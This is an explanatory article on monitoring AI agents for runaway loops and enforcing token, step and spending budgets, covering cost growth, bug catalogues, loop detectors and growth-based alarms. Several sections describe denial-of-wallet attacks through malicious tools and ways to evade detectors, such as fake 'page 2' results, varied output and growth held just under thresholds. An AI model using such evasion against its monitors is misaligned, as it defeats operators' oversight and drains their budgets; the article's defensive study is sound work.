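# Monitoring AI agents for abnormal execution and enforcing hard resource limits

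## How an agent run uses resources, and where controls can act

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results. People use agents to repair software, do research and carry out other jobs that take many steps, often with nobody watching. The company that runs the model charges for the text it reads and writes, tools use computer time, and some actions have outside effects, such as sending a message or altering a database. Since the work normally ends only when the model stops requesting actions, an agent that has gone wrong can continue for hours and run up a large bill.

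Operators can control this with monitors and hard limits. A monitor is a program or model that reads measurements of the agent's work and raises an alarm when something looks abnormal. A hard limit caps how much of a resource the agent can use, and that amount is called a budget. Software outside the model enforces the limit by refusing further work once the agent reaches it.

### The agent loop

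A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It handles text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. The input to a single call is the model's context, and the context window is the most the model can take in at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents build on such a model, using the open-source code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as its example. According to the paper, most popular agents share Codex's basic design.

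The program around the model assembles a context from standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a structured request to call one or more tools, for example to read a file or run a command. The model executes nothing itself, so the program runs the requested tools, appends the request and the results to the context, and sends the longer context back. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

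Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, includes an example of an agent asked to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the file and its test file. After that, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass. Its fourth response is plain text reporting the fix, so the loop ends.

A step is one pass through the loop, consisting of a model call and any tool calls it makes. A run is all the steps taken on one task until it finishes or is stopped, so the example is a run of four steps. Anthropic calls a step a "turn", but *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Anyone setting a cap in turns should check which meaning applies. A cap of two turns would have stopped Anthropic's example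 before the agent edited anything.

A run's execution state is everything software can record about it at a given step, including its calls, results, errors, context size, spending and progress. Telemetry is the stream of these measurements that a run emits. The execution state can hold more than the context, because agents often store a full transcript but send the model only a shortened version. A monitor that reads the transcript can therefore count repeated failures that are no longer in the model's context.

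### Why cost outruns the number of steps

In the simplest design the agent sends the whole history again with every call. A tool result that arrives at step 3 is part of the input at step 4, at step 5 and at every step after that, and the provider bills for it each time. Suppose the first input has P tokens and every tool result adds T more. The first call processes P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the call numbered k processes P + (k − 1)T. Over N calls the total is

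N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

which is the formula that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give for an agent that keeps all its tool results. The second term grows with the square of N. With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, a run of 50 calls processes 1,325,000 input tokens and a run of 100 calls processes 5,150,000. Twice the calls cost nearly four times the input, and the hundredth call alone takes in 101,000 tokens.

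The formula assumes that every result is the same size and that nothing else lengthens the prompt, but the model's own replies lengthen it too. Besanson (2026), in the single-author preprint *Green SARC*, checked the pattern against 3,000 recorded runs of a coding agent with a median length of 61 model responses. He fitted each run's cumulative input to a curve with a linear and a squared term. The squared term was positive in every run, and its median coefficient was 216, compared with the 134 that steady growth would have given. Cumulative input in real coding runs can therefore grow faster than the formula predicts. Besanson attributes this to tool output and to agents rereading the same material. He found no such growth in ordinary chat logs, but his replay cut each prompt to a window of about 8,000 tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

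Agents can slow this growth through compaction, in which the program replaces older history with a summary or a selection when the context approaches a threshold. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares keeping the full history with keeping the context at a fixed size W. Over n steps, the fixed context processes at most n·W tokens in total, which grows linearly with n. If each step adds t tokens, the full-history design processes t(n + 1)/(2W) times that maximum. With t at 1,000 and W at 20,000, the ratio is about 2.5 after 100 steps and 25 after 1,000.

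Most deployed agents wait much longer than that before they compact. Tirmazi and colleagues give 95% of the allowed window as a typical trigger. In a window of a million tokens, an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step would take more than 900 steps to get there, and the squared term would apply throughout. They calculate that having Claude Fable 5 condense 800,000 tokens of history to 100,000 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes of writing time. Without compaction, a full context window would eventually stop a runaway run (one that keeps consuming resources without getting closer to finishing). Compaction removes this accidental limit, so the run can continue indefinitely at a high cost per step.

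Prompt caching lowers the price of repeated input. The provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when the next call begins with exactly the same tokens. On Anthropic's price list, reading cached tokens costs a tenth of the normal input rate on most models and less on some of the newest, down to a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. Storing tokens in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal rate, and OpenAI charges the same multiple for its default cache on GPT-5.6 and later models. The table prices the example above at $10 per million input tokens, Tirmazi and colleagues' figure for Fable 5, and leaves out the model's output. The last column assumes that at every call the whole earlier prompt is in a five-minute cache and is read at a tenth of the normal rate.

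| Model calls | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | $0.65 | $0.19 |
| 50 | 1,325,000 | $13.25 | $1.91 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | $51.50 | $6.31 |
| 200 | 20,300,000 | $203.00 | $22.61 |

The number of prompt tokens is the same with or without caching. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* lists 2,006 prompt tokens, including 1,920 that came from the cache. Bolin points out that with cache hits, the model's computation grows linearly with the length of the conversation. The cost still has a squared term, though with a smaller coefficient, because the provider charges a fraction of the normal price for each cached token on every call.

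A token budget counts repeated input in full, while a money budget counts it at the discounted price. That discount can disappear partway through a run, because any change near the start of the prompt can cause a cache miss. Bolin mentions a Codex bug that caused such misses by listing the tools in an inconsistent order. After a miss, the input for a step can cost ten times as much as before, even though the agent is doing the same thing.

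### What a monitor judges and what a budget counts

A monitor that assesses whether a run looks wrong may raise a false alarm on a run that is proceeding properly, or miss an agent that is repeating itself without making progress. For example, an agent that runs the same test command ten times may be stuck, or it may be fixing ten bugs one after another. To tell these cases apart, the monitor needs some information about what happened between the tests.

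A budget check tests only whether consumption has reached a set amount. Software can do this by comparing two numbers, without any information about the agent's task. The check therefore can't detect other kinds of failure. An agent that deletes the wrong files at its second step is still well within budget. Besanson makes a related point that rules on cost and rules on safety don't imply each other, so an agent can satisfy either one while breaking the other. A budget can also cut off legitimate work if someone sets it below what the task needs, which is a fault in the chosen limit.

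A soft limit triggers a warning or a review and lets the run continue, so it helps only if somebody reads the warning in time. In *Token Budgets*, a single-author preprint that collects 63 confirmed overruns, Khan (2026) observes that one retry loop can accumulate thousands of dollars in charges before an operator notices. A hard limit stops the run without human intervention, but spending can still exceed the limit, depending on when the software checks. Anthropic's SDK compares spending with the dollar cap after each response arrives, so the last response can push the total past the cap by an amount called the overshoot.

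### Why a good monitor still needs a budget behind it

No monitor can determine, for every agent run, whether it will ever finish. An agent with access to a command line can be asked to run any program and report back when it ends. If the agent does as told, its run finishes exactly when the program does, so a monitor that worked for every run could also determine whether any program halts. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for all programs and inputs. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tools engineers use to check termination therefore rely on approximations and sometimes reach no verdict.

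Turing's halting result rules out a procedure that correctly predicts whether every program will finish. No monitor can therefore guarantee to end every runaway run without ever interrupting one that would have finished. (A real computer has finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle but still hopeless in practice.) A procedure can still be right about most of the runs an operator will see. *SoK* (2025), a paper on agent security, calls predicting an agent's end state for arbitrary input equivalent to the halting problem, but it goes too far in concluding that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. Even a run that is certain to finish may take longer than anyone would want to pay for.

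A cap on steps guarantees that an agent's loop will end, which a monitor cannot do. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) gives a short proof. A counter rises by exactly one each round, and a check that no other setting can disable ends the loop when the counter reaches a fixed maximum. The loop therefore stops within that many rounds, whatever the model writes or the other stopping signals indicate.

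The guarantee holds only if each round ends. If a command never returns, the run stays in a single step and the counter stops increasing, so individual commands need time limits as well. Codex's shell tool accepts a timeout argument, but the model sets its value, so an operator who wants a hard limit has to impose a ceiling from outside. A cap on steps is also a poor limit on spending, because the cost of a step can rise considerably over a long run. Operators who want to limit both steps and spending need a separate budget for each.

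### Where a control can act

Between the model and the outside world there are five places where software can observe a run or refuse it further work.

- The agent's own code can keep a running total and check it before each model call.
- The framework, the library that runs the loop, can cap steps, as LangChain does with max_iterations and the OpenAI Agents SDK with max_turns.
- A gateway, a proxy that sits between agents and the model provider, can add up spending across many runs and refuse calls over budget.
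- The operating system can end a command or process that exceeds its allotted time, and can confine it to certain files and network addresses.
- The model provider can cap the length of a response and limit an account's requests or spending.

A control at any of these points covers only what passes through it. A gateway can monitor calls to the model but may miss a command running on the agent's own machine. The operating system can monitor that command but has no information about token prices. Besanson notes that a provider's limit on the number of requests lets a single very expensive request through. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox, the restricted environment for commands, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, so tools from outside servers have to supply their own safeguards. Frameworks have a similar gap. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Do Not Stop* that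 developers sometimes omit the step cap, set it to a value that has no effect, or attach it to a part of the program other than the one that repeats.

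## How runs come to consume without limit

A run can consume resources without limit because of a mistake in the agent's code or framework, or because an attacker wants to drain the owner's money. Real losses from mistakes are publicly documented, while the evidence on attacks comes mainly from experiments.

### Overruns on the public record

Khan found the 63 confirmed overruns by searching the public problem reports of 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". In 63 of the 110 entries Khan kept, a user described an overrun that had happened. Most of the other 47 record a gap that a maintainer acknowledged, or a request for a spending limit that the software lacked.

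Khan then grouped the entries by the mechanism that caused the cost. The table shows five of the eight groups, and its counts cover all 110 entries, including those without a confirmed overrun.

| Mechanism | Entries | How it raises costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | A call fails and the software repeats it, at a cost each time |
| Invisible costs | 22 | The software reports costs wrongly or not at all, so nobody notices the spending |
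| Growing context | 13 | Each step adds material that later calls process again |
| Missing budgets | 12 | The framework has no overall spending limit, or has one that stopped working |
| Fan-out to sub-agents | 11 | An agent hands work to several others, which spend at the same time |

The remaining 25 entries concern stored data (13), provider settings that a framework dropped without warning (6), and images or other media that inflated the cost of a call (6).

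Retrying makes sense when a fault is likely to pass, as when a server is busy. If the fault is permanent, further retries use more resources without improving the chance of success. Fan-out, where an agent starts several sub-agents at once, can also exceed a shared budget, because each sub-agent may check the budget before the software has recorded what the others are spending, so all of them go ahead.

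Features meant to control a run can also cause overspending. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because a fault made the agent compact its history repeatedly. Users filed at least ten similar reports between August and December 2025. In Mastra, an agent framework, the component that observes runs sent up to two million tokens in a single model call. A monitor built on a language model therefore needs its own budget.

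Some developers deliberately let the context grow. Khan quotes a maintainer of the smolagents framework who decided against truncating the record of earlier steps because doing so "would introduce silent errors". Zhang and colleagues support this concern with an experiment in which they gave agents 12 tasks that required information from earlier tool results. Agents on each of two providers completed at least 10 tasks with the full history, but only 2 when the software deleted earlier results. On a second set of tasks, which did not depend on old results in this way, keeping the full history raised the average cost by 21% to 36% compared with deleting or condensing it.

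The largest loss in Khan's catalogue is about $2,150, reported by a single user, and it dominates the total. Maintainers who fixed a fault often did so within a day or two of the report, but 55 entries describe bugs that remained unfixed, compared with 27 that a framework had fixed. Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. However, the catalogue is a collection of complaints, and users are very unlikely to complain about a limit that worked.

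A second rater classified the entries without seeing the original labels. Khan measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, a score that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The score was 0.837 for the type of case (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment or feature request) but only 0.44 for the mechanism. The raters agreed fairly well on invisible costs (0.78) and media costs (0.65) but often disagreed about the rest. The mechanisms overlap. For example, an agent stuck in a retry loop may also add to its context with every attempt. The table is therefore only a rough guide to what goes wrong, and the order of the smaller groups means little.

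The catalogue records the same kinds of failure in projects that different teams developed independently. It can't show how often agents overrun, because Khan selected projects and entries partly for having such failures and had no count of the runs that went well. Entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects also grew over that period. The catalogue doesn't include products with private code, such as the Cursor code editor.

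Khan also examined 20 popular projects chosen without regard to complaints about spending, and found relevant reports in 12 of them. This makes it less likely that the pattern came only from how the original search was done. But only one person classified these reports, and for more than half of them the evidence so far is a title and a first comment. A project with one bad run in a million also counts the same as one that fails every day.

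### Loops that only the model can end

Public reports reveal a fault only after someone has encountered it. Hou and colleagues instead searched source code for what they call infinite agentic loops, in which a program can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents without any effective condition to stop it. Every agent repeats itself by design, so the test is whether something other than the model's own output limits the repetition.

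The main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project. Its code for models from the provider Moonshot sends the conversation to the model and checks why the model stopped generating text. If the model stopped to request a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and sends it back. This repeats until the model returns something other than a tool request.

An ordinary run might take one or two searches. But the code has no counter or timer, so if the model keeps generating search requests, the loop continues and each call costs more than the last. The code's "break" instruction ends only a smaller loop that goes through the requested tools, and the outer loop continues.

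Two other cases begin with bad output from the model. LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it gets one it can parse and accept. It discards parsing errors and sets no maximum number of attempts. In an NVIDIA template for a virtual assistant, the code responds to a blank reply by adding a message that asks for real output and calling the model again. Retrying can fix an occasional bad reply, but if the model keeps failing in the same way, both programs will keep calling it.

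The researchers built a tool that searches for such loops by analysing code without running it. The tool maps how control passes between model calls, tools and agents, including connections that a framework makes internally, and finds the cycles. It then discards any cycle that an effective limit covers. It found 340 candidates in 6,549 Python repositories using eight agent frameworks. A language model, GPT-5.5, narrowed these to 74 findings, and two of the researchers inspected each one. They confirmed 68 infinite loops in 47 projects. The other six findings had limits that the tool had missed. One of them relied on a framework's default cap of three iterations.

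Loops without a retry limit were the largest group, with 17 of the 68. Another 16 were tool-calling loops like the one in bisheng, and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on the number of turns. Two frameworks, LangGraph and AutoGen, accounted for 45 of the findings. Both let developers create a loop by connecting components, so the code may contain no visible loop to remind them to set a limit.

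The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, which probably understates how common these loops are. When the researchers checked alerts from two other methods, they found seven more loops that their tool had missed. The filtering step was also inconsistent, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops in two repeat runs on the same 340 candidates. However, the researchers confirmed the loops by reading code, so their findings show that endless repetition is possible in these projects, not that any user has experienced it.

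### Why a limit can miss the loop

All 68 loops lack an effective limit on the part that repeats, but a program can have this fault even when it contains a limit. Suppose an agent may take at most 10 steps to write a draft, and a second model evaluates the draft and sends it back until the quality is high enough. Each rejection gives the agent another 10 steps, so after 100 rejections it could have taken 1,000 steps without exceeding its limit. The program also needs a limit on the number of drafts or on the total steps across all drafts.

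A limit can also miss a loop that runs within a single agent step. The bisheng loop is inside the function that calls the model, so the surrounding agent makes one request and waits for one reply. A cap on the agent's steps would count the whole series of searches as one step, so an operator could set the cap to 5 and still pay for hundreds of model calls.

Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks apply default budgets wherever a loop can form, extend those budgets to everything the loop triggers, and warn developers about any loop the budgets don't cover. At present, developers do most of this work themselves, and they have to know where the program repeats before they can choose what to count.

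### Deliberate exhaustion

Attackers can also exploit an unlimited loop. Hou and colleagues point out that people who can give an agent a document, a support ticket or a web address may be able to influence its results and errors, and therefore whether it continues. In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone makes a victim's pay-per-use system run up costs. A budget limits the victim's loss, but the attack can still use up the money set aside for legitimate work and leave that work unfinished.

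Zhang and colleagues tested this with a malicious tool that the agent already had permission to use. The tool returned plausible results designed to increase the agent's spending, usually by adding bulk and encouraging further calls. The victim paid for the added material again at each later step. The attacker didn't need a password or access to the victim's computer.

The main experiment had 243 runs across six model families, some under attack and some ordinary. The researchers calculated dollar costs for the runs with a listed price in a larger set of 256. Of the 69 priced attack runs, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive ordinary run cost $0.025.

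That comparison includes only nine ordinary runs. In another experiment by the same researchers, longer legitimate tasks averaged about $0.10 each, so a run that passes $0.10 is not necessarily under attack. The dollar figures for the attacks use list prices and ignore discounts for cached input. The researchers also capped both turns and spending in those runs, so such an attack could cost more than $3.40.

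The paper reports one attacked run that processed 14,293 times as much input as its first call. The ratio is this high partly because each session began with a prompt of only 2 to 10 tokens. On the same model, Mistral-Large, ordinary runs typically processed about 24 times their first input, while runs under the same kind of attack typically processed about 4,300 times. By that measure, the attack increased the input roughly 180-fold.

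Most of the increase seems to come from making the agent take more turns. Across the combinations of model and attack, the average number of turns had a correlation of 0.79 with the growth in input. When attacked and ordinary runs all had four turns and four tool calls, the attacked runs cost between 12% less and 31% more. The extra material made little difference over such a short run.

An operator can't count on the model to end such a run early. In 11 runs of one attack on Llama 3.3 70B, more than half ended after a single model call, but one processed over 2,400 times its first input. Several of the tested models are well behind the current generation, so newer agents may be easier or harder to keep running.

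Zhang and colleagues then searched the code in 3,830 public repositories for limits on tokens, request rates, repeated calls and spending. The repositories were for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and most contained tool servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Only 71 (1.9%) had any of these limits, and none had all four.

Manual checks of a sample supported the classifications, but the scan covered only the tools' side of the connection and could find only safeguards visible in the code. The paper argues that the program running the agent should enforce the limits, because only that program has the budget and the task and controls whether to make another call. The low figure shows that an agent can't rely on the tools it uses for protection, but the scan didn't measure how many agents have limits of their own.

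Security specialists have started to give the problem more weight. In August, OWASP (2026), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a new list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. "Unbounded consumption" rose from tenth place to sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The category covers any application that allows excessive use of a model, including repeated querying to try to copy it.

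The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement as well as recorded incidents. OWASP acknowledges that its top risk, prompt injection (input that makes a model behave in ways its developer didn't intend), would not make the list on incident counts alone. The rise to sixth place is therefore a sign of growing concern rather than a count of attacks.

The security company Forcepoint simulated one scenario from the list, in which a research agent follows endless related topics supplied by a poisoned source. According to SC Media, an agent without limits made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10, while an agent with several limits stopped after one call and $0.02. Forcepoint set both the 500-call maximum and the price of $0.02 per call, so the $10 total follows from its settings. The company had not seen this attack in the real world.

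OWASP's list also describes how such spending can get past a provider's rate limits. In its example, a turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100. Each request stays within its allowance, but the total across many long sessions reaches hundreds of dollars. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher behind the simulation, adds that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work. A company may therefore have the figures that would reveal a runaway run but nobody responsible for checking them.

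## What a monitor records, and simple rules for spotting trouble

A monitor can only use what software has recorded about a run, so building one starts with recording each step. The simplest monitors apply fixed rules to these records, such as raising an alarm when an agent keeps making the same call or when its input suddenly grows. These rules need no training and run almost instantly, but each catches only a narrow kind of trouble.

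### The record of each step

The table shows what a monitor might have on one step, in which a coding agent runs a program's tests. The values are invented.

| Field | Example | Use to a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | run_command | Counting calls to each tool |
| Arguments | pytest tests/ | Recognising a repeated call |
| Result | 3 failed, 41 passed | Seeing whether a repeat changed anything |
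| Error | none | Counting failures in a row |
| Latency | 8.2 seconds | Noticing a tool that hangs |
| Input and output tokens | 13,500 and 220 | Following the growth of the context |
| Cost | $0.15 | Adding up spending |
| Parent run | run 52 | Charging a sub-agent's work to the run that started it |

The last field matters once agents start other agents. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published an account by a team that runs agents in production and records each sub-agent's steps under its parent's. Without that link, ten sub-agents look like ten cheap runs, and the agent that started them appears to have spent almost nothing.

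The same team sends its records out in batches so that no tool has to wait for the storage system. If that system goes down, the agents keep running and the team loses some telemetry. Because of the batching, a monitor that reads the stored records gets the record of each step late, and a fast loop can use up a budget before any alert goes out. The team therefore puts loop detection and call limits inside the agent's own program and uses alerts for problems that build up slowly.

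OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, gives these fields common names, so one monitor can read records from agents built on different frameworks. It calls the record of a single operation a span. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for running a tool, with fields for the tool's name, the call's identifier and the class of any error, such as "timeout". *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for calls to an agent, whose fields include the conversation's identifier, the numbers of input and output tokens, and the number of input tokens the provider wrote to or read from a cache.

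The agent span has no field for cost, so software has to calculate it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that does this after every model call, using the reported token counts and the model's prices. Such a calculation also needs the cache counts, because cached tokens are discounted.

By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out a tool's arguments and results because they may contain private data, but a loop detector needs them. The default record shows that an agent called its search tool 12 times, but not whether it ran the same search each time. An operator can switch these fields on, or store the content elsewhere under tighter access controls and keep only a reference to it in the span. The operator can also run the detector inside the agent's program and send out only its verdict.

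The field names are still changing, so a rule that looks for only one name can stop working after an upgrade without anyone noticing. Greptime (2026) lists revisions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and release 1.40 added the cache counts. OpenTelemetry also tells developers of existing software to keep using the old names by default, so a monitor may receive both old and new names. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August.

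### Warning signs that build up over several steps

One record rarely shows trouble, since failed commands and large files are part of ordinary work. Monitors therefore calculate quantities that span several steps.

An error streak is the number of failures in a row. The types of error help explain the streak. Five timeouts from one server suggest a lasting fault, while five different errors may come from an agent working through a problem. OpenDev sorts errors into types such as a missing file or a rate limit, gives the model a matching hint, and ends the loop after three failed attempts to recover. An error streak can't reveal a tool that runs without errors but keeps returning nothing useful.

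Spending is easier to judge against what the same agent usually spends. The team in the CNCF account raises an alert when a run costs more than a set multiple of that agent's rolling average. In *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) suggests starting with thresholds of five times the average tokens per session or three times the usual rate of tool calls. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of data first, because thresholds based on too little history produce false alarms. AWS gives no test results for these multiples.

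A run reaches five times the average input well before it is five times as long, because total input grows faster than the number of steps. In the earlier example, an agent starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step. If the average run makes 50 calls and uses 1,325,000 input tokens, a longer run passes five times that total at its 114th call, when it is little more than twice the usual length. Many legitimate tasks are twice as long as the average. A rolling average also drifts, so if a faulty update makes every run use more tokens, the average rises too and the alerts stop.

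The time since the last verified progress is the measure closest to the definition of a runaway run. In a progress check, software that the agent does not control tests whether the run has reached a stated milestone. For a coding agent, the milestone could be that a failing test now passes. The monitor counts the steps, minutes or dollars since a check last succeeded, which lets it tell a long productive run from a stuck one. But someone has to define the milestones, which is easy with a list of tests and hard with an open-ended research question.

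### A loop detector, step by step

Repeated calls are the commonest target for a simple rule. A detector could compare the full text of every call, but it is quicker to compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and two different texts almost never share one. The detector does the following after each tool call:

1. It writes the arguments in a standard order, so that the same call always produces the same text.
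2. It joins the tool's name, the arguments and the result, and calculates the hash.
3. It adds the hash to a list of the most recent w calls and drops the oldest entry. This list is the sliding window.
4. It counts how often the new hash appears in the window, and raises an alarm if the count has reached k.

Suppose w is 20 and k is 3. An agent tries to read a file that doesn't exist, gets an error, lists a directory, and tries to read the same file again. The two failed reads have the same hash, so the count is 2. A third attempt raises the alarm, even if the agent made other calls in between.

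The window's size limits the length of cycle the detector can catch. An agent that repeats a cycle of L different calls triggers the alarm only if (k − 1) · L + 1 is no more than w. With a window of 20 and three repeats, the longest detectable cycle has nine calls. An agent that cycles through ten different calls never triggers the alarm, because no call appears three times in the window. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample code with a default window of only 5, so the first call of a longer cycle has dropped out of the window by the time the cycle repeats. The CNCF team blocks identical consecutive calls, which would not stop an agent that alternates between two calls.

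Developers also have to choose whether to include the result in the hash. OpenDev hashes only the tool's name and arguments, and raises an alarm when the same hash appears three times within 20 calls. It can therefore check a call before running it and stop the third identical one, which is valuable when the call sends a message or makes a payment. But an agent that reruns its tests after each bug fix also triggers the alarm on the third run within 20 calls, even if it is making progress.

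If the hash includes the result, calls that return "3 failed", "2 failed" and "1 failed" get different fingerprints and raise no alarm. But the detector must then wait for each result, so it can only catch a loop after the third call has taken effect. Results that contain a date or a running time differ on every call, which hides a real loop unless the program removes those parts first. An operator can combine the two designs by checking before the call for tools with outside effects and after it for all other tools.

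When OpenDev's detector first fires, the program skips the call and adds a warning to the model's context. If the agent makes the same call again, the program pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* justifies this second step by noting that a model can ignore a warning but can't bypass a pause.

Evidence on how often a warning is enough is limited. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that uses open-source models to process DNA-sequencing data. Its detector fired 14 times across six sessions, each time prompting the model to write its summary. The repetition stopped in 12 cases, and in the other two the agent continued until it reached a cap on calls. Warnings suited this agent because the model tended to repeat calls when its task was already complete. Prompting an agent to finish may help less when it is stuck on an unsolved problem.

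### Where matching goes wrong

An agent waiting for a slow job has good reason to repeat the same call. It checks the status of job 17, reads "running", and checks again a minute later. The tool, arguments and result are all identical, so adding the result to the hash doesn't distinguish these checks from a stuck loop. In OpenDev, a user's approval covers only one call before detection resumes, so a long job could prompt the user repeatedly. Exempting status checks from the rule would fix this, but then an agent could wait indefinitely for a job that has crashed. It is better to provide a tool that waits for the job and returns once, with its own time limit.

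The opposite error occurs when an agent repeats itself in different words. Searches for "cheap flights to Paris" and "low-cost Paris flights" have different hashes, so comparing hashes misses the repetition, and an agent can produce such variations endlessly. *AgentLoop* (2026) instead measures how similar the arguments and results are to earlier ones. This requires a similarity threshold, which *AgentLoop* treats as a setting with no theoretical basis. If the threshold is too loose, an agent reading through a long document page by page will look like one that is stuck.

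Attackers can exploit the same weakness. In one attack that Zhang and colleagues built, a malicious search tool reports that there are more matches on page 2. The agent's next call asks for page 2, so its arguments are new. Another version changes the format and length of the tool's output to evade rules that check for repeated text. The amount of text these attacks add to the context is harder to hide.

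### A rule for sudden growth

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a rule that ignores what the agent is doing and looks only at the size of its input. Let p₁ be the number of tokens in the run's first input, and Δ the increase from one input to the next. The rule fires when

Δ > A, or when Δ > R · p₁ and Δ > 2,000

where A is an absolute threshold and R a ratio. The researchers define three settings. Suppose a run's first input has 3,000 tokens, the second 3,900 and the third 13,500. The increase of 900 passes under every setting, and the last column shows what happens at the increase of 9,600, which is 3.2 times the first input.

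| Setting | A | R | Increase of 9,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5,000 | 2 | Fires on both tests |
| Moderate | 10,000 | 3 | Fires on the ratio |
| Relaxed | 50,000 | 10 | Does not fire |

The ratio makes the rule more sensitive for runs that start small. The 2,000-token minimum keeps it from being too sensitive, since a run that starts with 10 tokens would otherwise trigger an alarm by growing by 31. In the moderate setting, the ratio matters only when the first input is below about 3,333 tokens, because three times any larger input exceeds 10,000. For an agent with long instructions and many tool descriptions, the rule is therefore a limit of 10,000 new tokens per step.

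If the agent's program estimates the size of the next input before sending it, it can refuse the call and avoid the charge. A monitor that relies on the provider's token counts detects the jump only after the owner has paid for it. The check took a median of 3.3 millionths of a second in the researchers' measurements.

### How the growth rule performed

To measure false alarms, the researchers ran 210 legitimate scenarios on each of five combinations of provider and model. The moderate rule fired in 2 of the 1,050 runs, both of which had unusually small first inputs. Setting a floor of 768 tokens on the ratio's denominator, so that any smaller first input counted as 768, removed both false alarms. A floor of 512 could not remove either, because three times 512 is still below the 2,000-token minimum.

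They compared this variant with a much simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens, on recordings of six attacks, one of each type. Both rules stopped all six.

| Rule | False alarms in 1,050 runs | Mean step at which it acted | Share of the attack let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rule with floor | 0 | 2.33 | 5.1% |
| Fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens | 0 | 4.67 | 26.1% |

The growth rule acted more than two steps earlier, when the attacks had done about a fifth as much damage. The original rule, without the floor, let through slightly less (4.13%) but raised two false alarms. The variant's zero false alarms may not hold on other runs, because the researchers chose the floor after seeing which runs had caused the false alarms and tested it on those same runs.

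A larger doubt is that the legitimate runs were short, averaging about three steps. They contained 2,292 increases in all, so the rule had few chances to go wrong. If every increase carried the same risk, a run of 61 model calls, the median in Besanson's coding data, would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm. This estimate is rough because both false alarms came from unusual starting conditions. The researchers also ran 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps with the rule on, and all 60 finished when there was no spending cap. Still, neither test resembles a long coding session. OpenDev can read up to five files at once, and its developers put a typical file at 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. An agent that kept all that text could add 15,000 tokens in one ordinary step. OpenDev avoids this by moving any output longer than 8,000 characters into a file and showing the model a short preview.

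Zhang and colleagues combined the growth rule with caps on input size, tool calls and spending. When they switched off only the growth rule, the caps still stopped every recorded attack. For five of the six attack types, however, the caps acted two to four steps later, after 4 to 15 times as much spending. The growth rule made no difference for the sixth type, which spread its requests over several tools.

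Someone who knows the thresholds can also stay below them. The researchers built a run that started with a large input and grew by 9,999 tokens per step. The growth rule never fired, and the cap on the size of a single input ended the run at the third step, after it had spent about $0.10. The rule can also miss steady growth when there is no attacker. The agent in the earlier example adds 1,000 tokens per step, a tenth of the moderate threshold, and would reach 200 calls and 20.3 million input tokens without setting off an alarm.

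## Statistical alarms trained on normal runs

A statistical monitor learns how healthy runs usually proceed and raises an alarm when a run departs from that pattern, so it can catch problems that people did not anticipate when writing fixed rules. Statisticians call this one-class detection because the training data contains only healthy runs. It suits agents because failures are rare and take many forms, while an operator with a working agent collects healthy runs every day.

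A departure from the pattern isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent can reach the right answer by an unfamiliar route. It can also reach a wrong answer without departing from the pattern. Somebody also has to confirm that the training runs were healthy. If some of them contained loops, the monitor would treat looping as normal.

### Scoring a step by how surprising it is

In the single-author preprint *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built a monitor of this kind and tested it on thousands of runs. The monitor first turns each step into 43 numbers, in three groups that Dubey calls channels. The text channel has 32 numbers, calculated from the three-character sequences in the step's output, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Four numbers summarise how uncertain the model was about the tokens it wrote. The other seven describe the action, including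 its type, how long it took, how much output it produced and whether it failed.

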